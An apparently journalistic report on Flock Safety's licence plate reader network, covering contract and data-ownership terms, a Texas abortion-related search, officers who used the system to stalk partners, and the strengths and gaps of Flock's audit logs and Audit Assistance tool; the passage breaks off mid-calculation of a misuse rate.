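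Flock has long treated access to the data as its customers' decision. Stanley reported in 2022 that when Langley was asked whether immigration authorities could use the system, he said Flock "would not be in a position to stop them" where state law allowed it. That answer is hard to reconcile with the 2025 pilots, in which Flock dealt directly with the federal agencies.

### The abortion search in Johnson County, Texas

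In May 2025 an officer at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched about 83,000 Flock cameras for a woman who had given herself an abortion. Flock claimed just over 80,000 cameras that year, so the search covered roughly the whole network, including cameras in states where abortion is legal. The officer's stated reason was "had an abortion, search for female".

Sheriff Adam King said the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and his deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock also defended the search, saying she was a missing person and had never been under criminal investigation. It called the reporting misleading.

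Court and police records that 404 Media and the EFF published in October 2025 contradict part of that account. In an affidavit, the lead detective described a death investigation of a "non-viable fetus". Deputies had collected evidence of the abortion and asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman. The prosecutors said state law did not allow it.

The deputies may also have been worried about her health, and the affidavit doesn't rule out that they ran the search to find her quickly. But Flock's statement that there was no criminal investigation was wrong. The company had apparently relied on what the sheriff's office told it, and any defence of a search is weaker when it rests on the word of the agency that ran the search.

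None of the agencies that owned the cameras had to approve the search. An agency in Illinois or Washington State could have found the search in its log afterwards if someone had looked for it.

### Neighbourhoods, shops and schools

Flock's private customers include schools, businesses, residential communities, parks and places of worship, according to BGR. They can look through the records of their own cameras, but that doesn't give them access to the police network.

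Private camera owners can also make their own hot lists. Stanley reported in 2022 that an owner could enter plates and get an alarm when a camera spotted one. A shop could list the car of someone it had banned for stealing, and a school could list the car of a parent under a court order to stay away. Flock separately checks plates from private cameras against police hot lists and alerts the police to any matches.

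Private customers can add a plate to their own hot list even if it isn't linked to a crime. Suppose a housing estate has a camera at its only entrance. The camera records nearly every trip in or out by car, so a board member with access could work out when a neighbour leaves for work. The board member could also add a visitor's plate to the hot list and get an alert whenever that visitor came. Stanley warned about this sort of snooping and pointed out that neighbourhood administrators don't get even the training and oversight that police do.

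Private customers decide whether police can see their records. Markovich found that the network Arizona police searched included cameras from businesses and community groups that had opted in. Langley described police as the "actual end-user" of the system even when a neighbourhood or hotel pays for the camera, because they are usually the only ones who look at it. Residents who vote for a camera at their gate may therefore be adding it to a police network. If a city council refuses to lease cameras, its police may still be able to search private ones in the city.

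In October 2025 Flock announced a partnership with Ring, Amazon's home security company, that would have let police using Flock ask owners of Ring doorbell cameras for video of a particular incident. Owners could have chosen whether to send it. Many people objected, especially after Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement about finding lost pets with AI and neighbours' cameras. Ring cancelled the partnership in February 2026 before the companies had connected their systems, according to News From The States, so police never received Ring video this way. The cancellation didn't affect private customers who lease cameras from Flock.

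### Flock's own staff

Flock stores all of these records on servers it runs, and some of its employees can open them. A company needs some such access to repair faults and help customers, but Flock has also used it to train its software and sell its products.

In April 2026, 404 Media reported that Flock's representatives had used live cameras at a Jewish community centre in Dunwoody, Georgia, for sales demonstrations. The feeds they opened included a children's gymnastics room, a playground, a school and a pool. Langley formally apologised to the centre and acknowledged "poor judgment", and the company promised more transparency and stronger privacy limits. Flock also said that "claims of inappropriate conduct by our employees are false".

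The apology and the denial are consistent if Flock meant that its staff had only a commercial purpose. The reporting doesn't prove that anyone had a worse motive. But parents who took their children to gymnastics had no reason to expect a salesperson to show the room to potential customers, and a business purpose doesn't make that acceptable.

The demonstrations are part of a pattern that includes the searches by Flock's fake police department and the unexplained "Flock Intelligence" account in Dunwoody's logs. To find out what Flock's employees have looked at, a customer has to rely on a log that Flock keeps.

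### What it means for a customer to own the data

When asked who can access the data, Flock typically answers that "customers own and control their data" (*Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler*, 2026). In practice, customers choose the retention period and the sharing settings, and the contract determines what else ownership includes.

According to van Pelt's *Flock is altering the deal. Pray it does not alter it further*, that contract usually consists of an order form, a master services agreement, a deployment plan and a list of fees for reinstalling cameras. The order form often appears in city council minutes. A council member who reads only that form won't see the general terms, which contain most of the rights over data.

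Flock rewrote its terms in February 2026. Have I Been Flocked counted 147 changes from the December version in *The Deal has been Altered Further* (2026). In an ACLU article that April, Stanley criticised four results of the changes Flock had made over seven months.

1. The earlier terms said that Flock "shall not sell Customer Data". The new ones left this out.
2. Flock gained the exclusive right to decide how, when and in what format customers get access to their data. Stanley cites a report that some customers receive low-resolution copies without time stamps.
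3. Flock gained a perpetual right to use customer data to "support and improve" its services, even after the customer has left.
4. The terms gave Flock more protection from liability, sent disputes to private arbitration under Georgia law, and made it harder for a town to leave, even if its council refused to fund the contract.

Flock replied that nothing had changed in customers' ownership or control. The contract still used the word "ownership", but its terms did not let a town fully decide who could use its data or fully take the data back, as an owner normally can. The missing promise on sales is weaker evidence against the company, because it gave Flock more freedom to sell data but nobody has shown that Flock did so.

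Flock reversed some of this within months. In *Building on Trust*, Haley (2026), the company's chief legal officer, announced new terms that again promise not to sell customer data, no longer restrict a council's reasons for refusing to fund a contract, and ban using the system to stalk or harass people. He describes the promise not to sell data as clearer wording for an old commitment, without mentioning that Flock had removed the promise.

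His summary lists no change to the perpetual licence or to arbitration. The new terms apply only to customers whose contracts refer to the version on Flock's website. A town that signed a fixed agreement keeps its original terms. Berkeley's agreement, for example, gave Flock a perpetual licence to anonymised data derived from the city's records, and let Flock transfer the contract to a buyer of the company without asking the city.

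Older agreements may also allow sharing that a department's settings block. The ACLU found a clause in Flock's standard contract with police that let the company disclose an agency's data "for investigative purposes", even if the department had restricted the data to its own officers. Under the 2026 terms, sharing data without the customer's authorisation counts as a breach unless the agreement specifically permits it. A town with the older clause has arguably given that permission already and would need to have the clause removed to withdraw it.

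Legal demands bypass the settings. Because Flock stores the records, an investigator with a warrant or subpoena may be able to go to the company instead of the town. Flock's earlier terms also let it hand over confidential customer information without a court order if a government agency asked and someone was in imminent danger. Haley says the company has removed that provision and will leave such decisions to customers. The change affects only voluntary disclosure, because Flock must still obey a valid court order whatever its contracts say.

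Deleting records before a legal demand arrives is the surest way to protect them. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) called the seven-day default retention period the most consequential of Flock's August reforms. A department that adopts it would have about three weeks' less data to hand over.

### What residents can find out

Many police departments publish a transparency portal, a web page hosted by Flock that typically shows the number of cameras, how long data is kept, the number of recent searches and the outside agencies that have access. Each department decides how much of this to include.

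The Pew Research Center studied 1,517 of these portals in 2026. Flock claims 5,000 police agencies as customers, so the study covered fewer than a third of them, even if each portal belonged to a different agency. Some of the other agencies may have portals that are hard to find. A Flock representative told a Rhode Island town council that the product was the "most transparent law enforcement tool in the country". The ACLU of Rhode Island disagreed, because the company makes its portals hard to find and local police often disclose less than they could.

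Even a complete transparency portal doesn't show everyone who can see the data or how they have used it. If it lists a county sheriff, residents can tell that deputies are able to search their town's cameras, but not whether a deputy has done so on behalf of ICE. To find that out, they need the audit logs, which usually requires a public records request, and the logs depend on what officers typed as the reason for the search. The portal's list of police agencies also doesn't include the Flock employees who have access.

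State lawmakers have struggled to get answers too. In August 2026 a Flock employee testified before a West Virginia legislative committee. Some members found his answers unsatisfactory and sent written questions about security, accuracy and data sharing. *Flock Safety faces scrutiny from lawmakers over dodged questions* (Culvyhouse, 2026) reports that Flock sidestepped most of them. By October the lawmakers were warning that they might compel company officials to testify (Schulz, 2026, *Delegates Issue Friday Deadline For Flock To Answer Questions*). Langley had declined to appear at the US Senate hearing in September (Roll Call, 2026, *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing*).

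Haley and Matt Fanto, Flock's director of product security and privacy, appeared before the West Virginia committee on 9 November. Lawmakers asked about federal customers and access by Flock's staff, among other things. Much of the 90-minute session was about where the images go and who can see them, according to *Flock representatives go under legislative spotlight again* (McElhinny, 2026). Haley said he was there to "clarify the record", but delegate Tristan Leavitt complained that his opening statement had not addressed the questions in the lawmakers' last letter, then went through them one by one.

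Another delegate, Kayla Young, asked how many customers Flock had in West Virginia. Haley first said "a relatively small number", then that he didn't know, and finally that he believed it was around 10 or 11. He could not give even a range for the number of cameras in the state, but offered to find out.

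## Officers who searched for partners, former partners and acquaintances

An officer can track a former partner through Flock with his work login and without a warrant. He already knows her car and can easily get its plate number. He enters the number and a search reason, and gets the stored sightings of her car, with times and places.

Officers can make up the reason they enter for a search. Holmes (2026) reports in *Menasha officer sentenced for abusing Flock as statewide reckoning continues* that Josue Ayala, a Milwaukee officer, entered "investigation", the most common reason in a 2025 analysis of Wisconsin searches. Cristian Morales, an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, labelled searches for his ex-girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks. He ran seven of these searches, all while off duty, and each covered between 15,234 and 92,702 cameras.

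An officer can put a plate on a hot list and wait for an alert instead of searching repeatedly. A sheriff's deputy in the Florida Keys allegedly did this to a young actress he had met while providing security on a television set. According to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, he nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her. He used a system called Guardian, not Flock.

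An Indianapolis officer faces charges of using a colleague's login to search for his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, according to the Institute for Justice. San Jose fired an officer who had allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim on behalf of her abuser.

### Five officers

Jarmarus Brown was a police officer in Orange City, Florida. In the summer of 2024, he ran his girlfriend's license plate at least 69 times, her mother's at least 24 times and her father's at least 15 times, according to an affidavit that 404 Media obtained. Some accounts call her his ex-girlfriend. A colleague saw her car on his screen and told him to stop because he could get in trouble. Brown replied that he knew and was going to stop.

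A sheriff's office report cited by The Washington Post alleges that Brown called the woman on FaceTime to show her videos of her driving. It also alleges that he once went to her flat, grabbed her and reminded her that he carried a gun. When she threatened to call the police, he allegedly answered, "The police are already here."

Police arrested Brown in 2025. He pleaded no contest to unauthorised use of computers, accepting punishment without admitting guilt. In August 2026 a judge sentenced him to five years' probation and a $618 fine. The plea was to a computer charge, so it doesn't establish what happened at the flat.

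Ayala ran 179 searches over about two months in 2025 for a woman he had dated and another of her partners. TMJ4's *Former Milwaukee officer pleads guilty to misdemeanor for stalking ex-girlfriend* reports that one of the two victims was also a Milwaukee police officer. The victims found the searches by looking up their plates on Have I Been Flocked. The department learned of the allegation in December 2025, suspended Ayala and opened a criminal investigation, according to the Milwaukee Police Department's *Milwaukee Police Officer Charged with Misconduct for Misuse of Flock Technology* (2026).

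Ayala resigned in a deal with prosecutors, who charged him with attempted misconduct in public office, a misdemeanour, instead of a felony. He pleaded not guilty in March 2026 but changed his plea to guilty in June after they promised to recommend only a fine. Judge Kristela Cervera thought a fine alone was too lenient. In July she sentenced him to a year's probation and a $500 fine, according to CBS 58's *Former Milwaukee officer sentenced to probation for misusing Flock camera system*.

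Lee Nygaard, then police chief of the small town of Sedgwick, Kansas, searched for his ex-girlfriend's license plate 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times between June and October 2023. The *Integrity Bulletin* (2025) of KSCPOST, the state commission that certifies police officers, describes the case without naming him, but the search counts match. He followed the couple in a police vehicle, confronted the woman while she was being intimate with her boyfriend outside the city limits, and told her to get back to town.

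Nygaard at first claimed that he had searched for legitimate police purposes, then admitted that jealousy was involved. The commission revoked his certification, citing "unlawful acts concerning computers". The commission is a licensing body, so its finding was not a criminal conviction, and none of these accounts mentions a criminal charge. The Institute for Justice and TechSpot report that he resigned, while The Washington Post reports that his conduct led to his firing.

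The case of Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, never reached trial. He and Marci Bakely broke up in late 2023, but he kept texting her about where she had been. When she pressed him in July 2024 to explain how he knew, he told her he had used a "Flock camera". He insisted that it was a lapse of judgement and that he would never look again.

Months later Bakely entered her plate on Have I Been Flocked. The logs showed that Steffman had searched for her car and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times over about 13 months. She applied for a restraining order in August 2025. A judge called his conduct "concerning" but denied the request because she had no evidence that he was still stalking her.

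The judge suggested she complain to the local sheriff's office, which passed the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation. Its agents arrested Steffman in November 2025 on charges of stalking, harassment and misuse of plate readers, and alleged that he had targeted several people. He died in April 2026, and officials said it was suicide. The charges therefore remain allegations, but the search logs and his own texts are strong evidence that he tracked her.

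Sheriff George Oppedyk of Jerome County, Idaho, searched for his wife's vehicle hundreds of times between July and September 2025, according to records described in East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife's vehicle*. He said he was checking the system's reliability, though that would not obviously require using his wife's car every time. His successor, Gary Taylor, told The Washington Post that Oppedyk ran several searches a day in the weeks after a prosecutor complained about him to the state attorney general.

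In February 2026 the attorney general's office wrote that it could not prove a crime "beyond a reasonable doubt", and it did not charge him. The attorney general later added that Idaho has no separate crime of misusing plate readers. The Institute for Justice overstates this when it writes that the attorney general "concluded that no crime was committed", because the office wrote that it could not prove a crime, not that none occurred.

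Oppedyk retired in April 2026, about halfway through his term. East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff cancels Flock camera contract, redirects funds to deputy salaries* describes "thousands of illegal Flock searches" and a resignation in 2025. The earlier article is more reliable on the number because it is based on the records themselves. No court or prosecutor has found the searches illegal.

### Punishments

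The number of searches is a poor guide to the punishment. Morales, who made seven, received a longer jail term than many officers who made hundreds. He pleaded no contest in August 2026 to misconduct in office, and the judge rejected a plea deal that would have halved his jail time. According to WTAQ's *Judge rejects plea deal, gives ex-Menasha officer 6 months for tracking ex* (2026), he received six months in jail, followed by three years' probation, and may not work as a police officer or use Flock.

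One of the earliest convictions, in April 2023, was of Victor Heiar, a former police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas. He pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking after using Flock to monitor his estranged wife (Sedgwick County District Attorney, 2023). The judge imposed 24 months in jail but let him serve 18 months' probation instead.

An internal investigation in Niceville, Florida, found that officer Coty Hall had made 192 improper searches, some of them for a fellow officer he had been involved with. Prosecutors reduced four felony counts against him to misdemeanours, according to Mid Bay News. He pleaded no contest and received probation. Hall told The Washington Post that "pretty much everybody" in the department misused the system, but the police chief said an audit had found only one person who broke the rules.

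Alexander Vanny, a former deputy in Riverside County, California, received six years in prison, the longest sentence reported in these cases. A jury convicted him on ten charges, including stalking and unauthorised access to electronic data. Prosecutors said he had also followed his former fiancée around town and hidden a camera in her roommate's bathroom, so the sentence doesn't show how a court would punish Flock searches alone.

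Many other cases are unresolved. Frank McGrath, a deputy in Kenosha County, Wisconsin, resigned with severance pay after investigators found that he had used Flock to watch a fellow deputy he was dating. Prosecutors charged him with two felonies in August 2026. The largest alleged numbers of searches are also from pending cases. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, indicted on 100 felony counts, is accused of more than 10,000 searches, and a deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, who faces over 400 felony charges, is accused of more than 6,000.

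### What the victims described

Before Bakely knew about Flock, she installed three cameras around her home and scanned the walls with a hidden-camera detector. She also took her car to a mechanic three times to have it checked for trackers. None of this could have helped her, because a plate reader leaves nothing on the car or in the house.

When Heiar's wife took their children to breakfast at her father's house, Heiar began texting her, demanding to know where they were. He later described the restaurant where she had celebrated her birthday. He also described the children's day care centre, which she told police she had kept secret from him out of fear.

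One of Ayala's victims wrote to the court that she was "more often than not in a state of hypervigilance" and was being treated for anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. She had asked police to patrol outside her house. A sheriff's deputy in Wisconsin, whose plate a fellow deputy had searched 16 times in one day, told The Washington Post that she didn't leave her house for a week. Other women started driving relatives' cars.

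Even occasional searches can have this effect, according to Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, because an abuser wants to seem all-knowing and his victim only has to believe that he could be watching at any moment. Steffman's texts fit that description, since in each one he told Bakely that he knew where she had been without saying how.

Victims also had trouble finding someone they could safely tell. "Who do you turn the chief of police in to?" Bakely asked. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief allegedly used Flock to watch his ex-wife and told other officers to track her, and his deputy chief allegedly stalked her too. Both men resigned. Morales's former girlfriend avoided his department and went to the Appleton police, who opened the investigation.

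In Leechburg, Pennsylvania, Alexandria Griffith said she repeatedly warned the police and the district attorney's office that her husband, Officer Michael McSherry, was stalking and threatening her. He had sent her a screenshot of her license plate from a Flock competitor. She said both offices dismissed her. Within days, according to a police report, McSherry confronted her with a gun at her parents' home and shoved her and her four-year-old son.

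McSherry disputes that account of the confrontation but has said he regrets misusing the plate reader. He pleaded guilty to stalking and official oppression and served about 11 months in jail.

Tehrangi Chapman, an internal affairs detective who worked on the Ayala case, is also accused of misusing Flock. In July 2026, prosecutors charged him with felony misconduct in public office and with misusing a GPS device.

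A protective order against an officer doesn't automatically remove his access to Flock. Asad Zahir, an officer in Shively, Kentucky, allegedly ran 2,048 searches between January and May 2026 for two vehicles registered to the mother of his child. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reports that he ran 241 of them between 17 April and 6 May, while she had an order of protection against him. He averaged about 12 searches a day in that period, only slightly below his average for the five months. He faces criminal charges.

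### What the tallies count

The published totals grew quickly in 2026, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Institute for Justice list | 14 cases | Romantic stalking, with plate readers of any make |
| June | Same list | 18 cases | Same |
| August | The Washington Post | 50 officers | Any unauthorised purpose; 26 targeted partners or love interests, and 46 used Flock |
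| Early September | Institute for Justice database | 197 incidents | Stalking, other personal use, camera and police errors, other misuse |
| Mid-October | Same database | 279 incidents | Same |
| Late November | Institute for Justice list | 92 cases | Romantic stalking, with plate readers of any make |

The latest figure for romantic stalking is therefore 92, about five times the June total. Of those entries, 86 name Flock, including the doubtful Bonner Springs case.

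The much larger figure of 279 comes from the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which the institute launched in August. Besides officers who stalked someone, the database includes innocent drivers whom police stopped because of a misread plate, an officer who looked up his own cars, and a camera in Utah that officials removed because they couldn't work out who had installed it. The figure is therefore not a count of officers who stalked someone.

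Some stalking cases are probably still listed under unspecified personal use. In the early September copy of its list, the Institute for Justice put two Savannah officers in that category. It later moved them to stalking because one had allegedly searched for an ex-girlfriend and the other for a romantic rival. The Washington Post's count of 26 is also a minimum, because authorities had not named the targets in many of its other cases.

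The stalking list includes a few people who are not officers, such as emergency dispatchers and an intelligence analyst, and several entries that don't describe a romantic target. The institute writes that "nearly all" of the officers were charged and lost their jobs, but this no longer matches its list, where more than a quarter of the 92 entries mention no arrest, charge or referral for prosecution. A lieutenant in Fort Bend County, Texas, got a two-day suspension.

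Most of the targets The Washington Post identified were women, but the accused include both women and men. Some allegedly tracked a rival or a new partner's former spouse. In Mooresville, North Carolina, for example, prosecutors charged an officer with using Flock to follow her boyfriend's ex-wife.

The total rose from 18 to 92 in five months, but many of the new entries describe searches from 2025 or earlier that became known only after departments and reporters started checking the logs. The rise therefore doesn't mean that misuse increased fivefold in that time.

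### What is new about this kind of abuse

Police abused databases for personal reasons long before Flock existed. The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* reports that about a decade ago the Associated Press found hundreds of cases in which officers had used confidential records to look up romantic partners, neighbours, journalists and business associates. The motives and many of the targets were much the same as in the Flock cases.

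An officer who looks up someone's driving licence or criminal record learns who she is, where she officially lives and whether police have arrested her. These facts rarely change, so he has little reason to search again. But her car's location changes throughout the day, so each new Flock search may show him something new. This probably explains why so many of the Flock cases involve hundreds or thousands of searches for the same few people.

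Location records can also reveal what a person has deliberately kept private. An affidavit alleges that Morales used Flock to check whether his pregnant girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic. He then texted her that he had verified she hadn't gone, and accused her of lying. In Stow, Massachusetts, an officer allegedly used Flock and other databases to stalk a former partner who said she had changed her identity to escape him.

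Morales's conclusion was weaker than he seems to have thought. If no camera recorded the car near the clinic, the woman might still have gone there by another route or in someone else's car. Steffman once accused Bakely of going to see a man when she hadn't. A jealous officer can easily read too much into a few sightings, and the person he is watching can't correct the record if she doesn't know he has it.

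Langley has argued that the technology makes little difference to people like this. In an April 2026 talk, he said of a police chief in northern Georgia, apparently Steffman, "He was going to do this, one way or another." Some other cases support him. The officer in Bonner Springs allegedly put monitoring software on his estranged wife's computer and hid a camera in her bedroom, and Chapman allegedly admitted attaching a GPS tracker to his victim's car.

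But those methods are riskier for the officer, because he has to get into the house or reach the car, and the victim may find the device. Steffman worked 15 miles from Bakely's home, and he ran many of his searches between midnight and 4 a.m.

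## How misuse is detected, and how it escapes detection

Flock's system logged each of Steffman's roughly 600 searches, but Bakely brought them to light, not Steffman's department. Flock points to these audit logs whenever it answers questions about misuse. Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) calls them "tamper-proof" and says they often helped to identify the officers in reported cases. The logs are useful once an investigation has begun, because they give exact counts and times, but they have been much less reliable at prompting one.

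### What the logs record and who can read them

Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs* describes three kinds of log.

| Log | Whose searches it covers | Who can read it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation log | The department's own users | The department | Little: it has the user's name, the plate, the reason and any case number |
| Network log | Other agencies' users who searched the department's cameras | The department | The user's name and the plate |
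| Public log | Varies by department | Anyone, if the department publishes it | The name and the plate, and sometimes the reason and case number |

Only the organisation log still links a named officer to a plate. The network log did too until 11 December 2025, when Flock removed names, plates and vehicle fingerprints from it to protect officers and active investigations, according to a police reply quoted in Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*.

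A department can now see that another agency searched its cameras, but not whose car the officer was looking for. If a log entry looks odd, the department is supposed to phone the other agency and read out the entry's ID, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*. So only an officer's own department can easily notice that he keeps searching for the same car, and if he is the police chief, the people who might notice work for him.

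The search logs also don't show some uses of hot lists. When an officer adds a plate to a hot list, the system records the addition in a separate event log, which only some agencies can export. A reviewer who reads only the search logs wouldn't see that an officer had set an alert for his ex-wife's car.

### Empty and false reasons

In its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice obtained the reasons entered for 230,000 searches over two years. The three most common, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of the searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason, and nobody noticed.

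DeFlock Joplin, a campaign group in Missouri, requested the Joplin police department's logs and found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason, such as "suspicious" or "drugs". Fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case, the group told The Washington Post. Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* describes hundreds of thousands of log entries that contain only "inv", "sus" or "test".

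If an officer enters "inv" as the reason for a search, a reviewer has to ask him what he was investigating. Asking about nearly a third of Norfolk's searches, or roughly 75,000, would take 2,500 hours at two minutes each, more than a year's work for one person. A false reason is harder to catch than a vague one. Morales entered "welfare" for his searches, which looks like ordinary police work, so a reviewer would have no cause to ask about them.

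Some officers are vague on purpose. A police intelligence centre in the Houston area told them to "be as vague as permissible", according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*. The centre suggested, without evidence, that people might use Have I Been Flocked to retaliate against police. Flock Safety's *Policy Pulse* makes a better argument for caution, which is that a detailed reason can give away an active investigation if the log becomes public. But departments could redact those details before release and still keep them for their own reviews.

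In June 2025 Flock introduced a filter meant to block searches for impermissible purposes. Officers soon found that it accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe", according to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026). Flock then replaced the open text box with a menu of offence types, which it promises will make documentation clearer (*Offense Type Dropdown*). The menu should prevent nonsense entries such as "la la la la", but an officer can still select a false offence as easily as he could type one.

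Reviewers would probably find more misuse by ignoring the stated reasons and sorting the searches by officer and plate. An audit in Little Rock, Arkansas, found that an officer had searched for his ex-girlfriend's plate 28 times in ten days, a pattern that stands out in a sorted spreadsheet. But Flock's software exports the logs in 31-day blocks, so a reviewer would need about 13 files to see all of Steffman's searches.

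### How cases came to light

The Institute for Justice found that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the romantic stalking cases on its list. Most were discovered after victims went to the police, typically to report stalking more broadly. In Winnebago County, Illinois, for example, a deputy's searches emerged after his ex-girlfriend and her new partner applied for an order of protection.

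Victims' complaints expose misuse only when the victim suspects something. Steffman and Heiar revealed their tracking by texting women about where the women had been. An officer who keeps quiet about what he learns gives his victim little reason to complain, so officers who wanted their victims to know are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

People can also find out through the website Have I Been Flocked. Besides the Milwaukee and Braselton cases, it led to an investigation in Berkeley, Illinois, where an officer resigned after someone found their own plate on the site.

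Reporters and residents have also found cases by reading released logs. A Washington Post reporter noticed unusual searches by an officer in Georgetown, Indiana, whom police later arrested. Reporters at TCPalm, a Florida news outlet, spotted a pattern that led to the arrest of a Pinellas County deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. After a reporter's inquiry, the sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, fired a deputy who had searched for his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years.

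A Joplin police officer also resigned after his suspicious searches were discovered. In *Sunlight for the Surveillers*, van Pelt writes that residents found the searches in the published logs after 14 months of police oversight had missed them. Van Pelt runs Have I Been Flocked, so he has an interest in telling the story this way, but the Institute for Justice also lists the resignation.

Colleagues are well placed to notice misuse, but they don't always report it. A colleague who saw Brown's girlfriend's car on his screen warned him he could get in trouble. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy ran ten unauthorised searches for a co-worker who had no access of her own.

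Internal audits have become more important since the Institute first published its list. At least six of its entries now credit an audit, four of them dating from May 2026 or later, as do others in its wider database. In Albany, Georgia, five officers had lost their jobs and were under arrest by July after Audit Assistance, Flock's automated checking tool, flagged their searches. *Flock’s Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia*, a Flock press release on WBOC, calls this the tool's first publicly confirmed detection. The case shows that departments do sometimes catch their own officers. However, the Institute lists the five under personal use rather than stalking, so the case doesn't show that the tool catches stalkers.

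### Flock's efforts against the public log site

The website Have I Been Flocked exists because some police departments released Flock search logs without removing the license plates. A single log can include searches by thousands of other departments. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that the site had collected more than 2.3 million plates and that Flock responded by targeting the site's web hosts.

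Cyble, a company acting for Flock, filed the complaints. On 16 December 2025 Cloudflare, which hosted the site, put up a warning page labelling it as phishing. Van Pelt moved the site to another host, Hetzner, and Cyble complained there a day later. Van Pelt's *Flock and Cyble Inc. Pile on the Allegations*, on Have I Been Flocked?, reproduces a statement alleging that the site violated intellectual property rights and posed "an immediate threat to public safety".

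Cloudflare granted van Pelt's appeal on 8 January 2026, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock's Censorship Gambit Fails at Cloudflare (Part V)*. Hetzner kept the site online during its own review, and van Pelt later wrote in the site's *Takedown Notice Banner* that he had last corresponded with the host on 30 December. By October 2026 the site covered 243 million searches and 4.7 million plates, according to its *Search Flock ALPR Audit Logs*.

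Flock's worry about safety has some basis, since a suspect can check his plate on the site as easily as a victim can. But Flock's change to the network logs has probably hurt victims more than the takedown attempt did. The change removed the plate, which a victim needs to find searches for her car, and the officer's name, which she needs to prove who made them. Flock could have replaced each name and plate with a code that stayed the same across searches. Readers could then have spotted an officer who repeatedly searched for one car without learning who the officer or the car's owner was.

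Anyone who wants complete records now has to get the organisation log from the officer's own department. Flock's guide for police suggests they consider redacting plates, reasons and case numbers, negotiating a shorter period and charging a fee in advance. O'Neill (2026) describes the database of the site *Have I Been Flocked* as "quite incomplete", so a driver who finds nothing there can't conclude that nobody searched for her.

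### Audit Assistance

In April 2026, Flock launched Audit Assistance, a free, optional feature that scans a department's searches for suspicious patterns and notifies supervisors in the app. The Washington Post mentions repeated searches for one vehicle and searches by off-duty officers. Techlicious adds the example of an officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers. These patterns are better clues than the reason entered for a search, because an officer can't hide them by typing "investigation".

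The tool compares searches with the department's normal use (Croft, 2026, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*), so it could treat personal searches as normal in a department where they are common. It may also miss officers who search rarely. Morales ran only seven searches, although their timing might have exposed him. A detective watching a suspect's car can produce much the same search pattern as a stalker, so a supervisor has to look into each alert.

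Fairfax County, Virginia, tested the tool before its launch, according to Security Systems News' *Flock Safety introduces Audit Assistance tool for accountable public safety technology*. Most departments were slower to adopt it. On 4 August The Washington Post reported, citing a Flock spokesman, that roughly one in four agencies had turned it on. Nine days later the company said "more than one-third" had. The Post's article may have prompted some departments to act, or the first figure may already have been out of date. Nearly two-thirds had not adopted the free tool in its first 16 weeks.

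### The August 2026 announcement

On 13 August, Langley (2026) announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that Audit Assistance would become mandatory for all police customers by the end of the year. The system will also lock out a user whose searches meet its criteria for abnormal behaviour until an administrator reviews those searches.

Officers will have to enter a case code for every search, a step that had been optional since July 2025. The code must come from the department's records system, according to *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026). Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but the system will flag each of those searches for review.

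When Flock updated its announcement on 11 November, it still gave the end of 2026 as the deadline. As of early December, the tool and the case codes were promised but not necessarily in place everywhere.

The announcement was a change of position for Langley, who told Forbes in 2025, "I don't think it's our job to police the police." The EFF noted that in August he told the BBC that civil liberties groups were right about case numbers and said, "I think it should be required."

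A case number lets reviewers open the file and check whether the car is connected to the case. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told The Washington Post that the requirement would make lying harder and detection easier, at least in a department "well-managed enough to care". But Flock didn't explain in its announcement whether the software will check that the number is genuine or that the plate is connected to the case. An officer could enter the number of a real but unrelated burglary.

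The rule would also greatly change routine police work. In Joplin, where more than 97% of searches had no link to a case, officers would have to run far fewer searches, open many more cases, or enter some number just to satisfy the rule.

Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* lists both new requirements as changes for law enforcement customers, so they don't cover everyone with a login. Capelouto (2026) points out in *Flock tightens guardrails* that businesses and homeowners' associations often have less oversight than police.

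The ACLU supports giving every department Audit Assistance, but objects that the tool hasn't been independently tested. It argues that we can't tell whether the tool catches "95 percent of violators or 5 percent" without knowing how many officers misuse the system. Flock replies that departments identified more misuse after the launch. That suggests the tool catches some officers, but doesn't show what share of them. A simple first test would be to run it on the logs from cases that victims and reporters uncovered, and count how many of those cases it flags.

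### Is misuse rare?

Flock describes reported misuse as rare. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in the company, called the number of cases "infinitesimally small" in an interview with The Washington Post. The newspaper had found 46 officers accused of misusing Flock, which has about 140,000 active users a month:

$$\frac{46}{140{,}000}\approx0.033\%$$

That is about 1 user in 3,000. It is a floor, because it includes only officers whose cases became public. If only a share *d* of the officers who misuse Flock are ever caught, the true rate is

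$$\text{misuse rate}=\frac{46}{140{,}000\times d}$$

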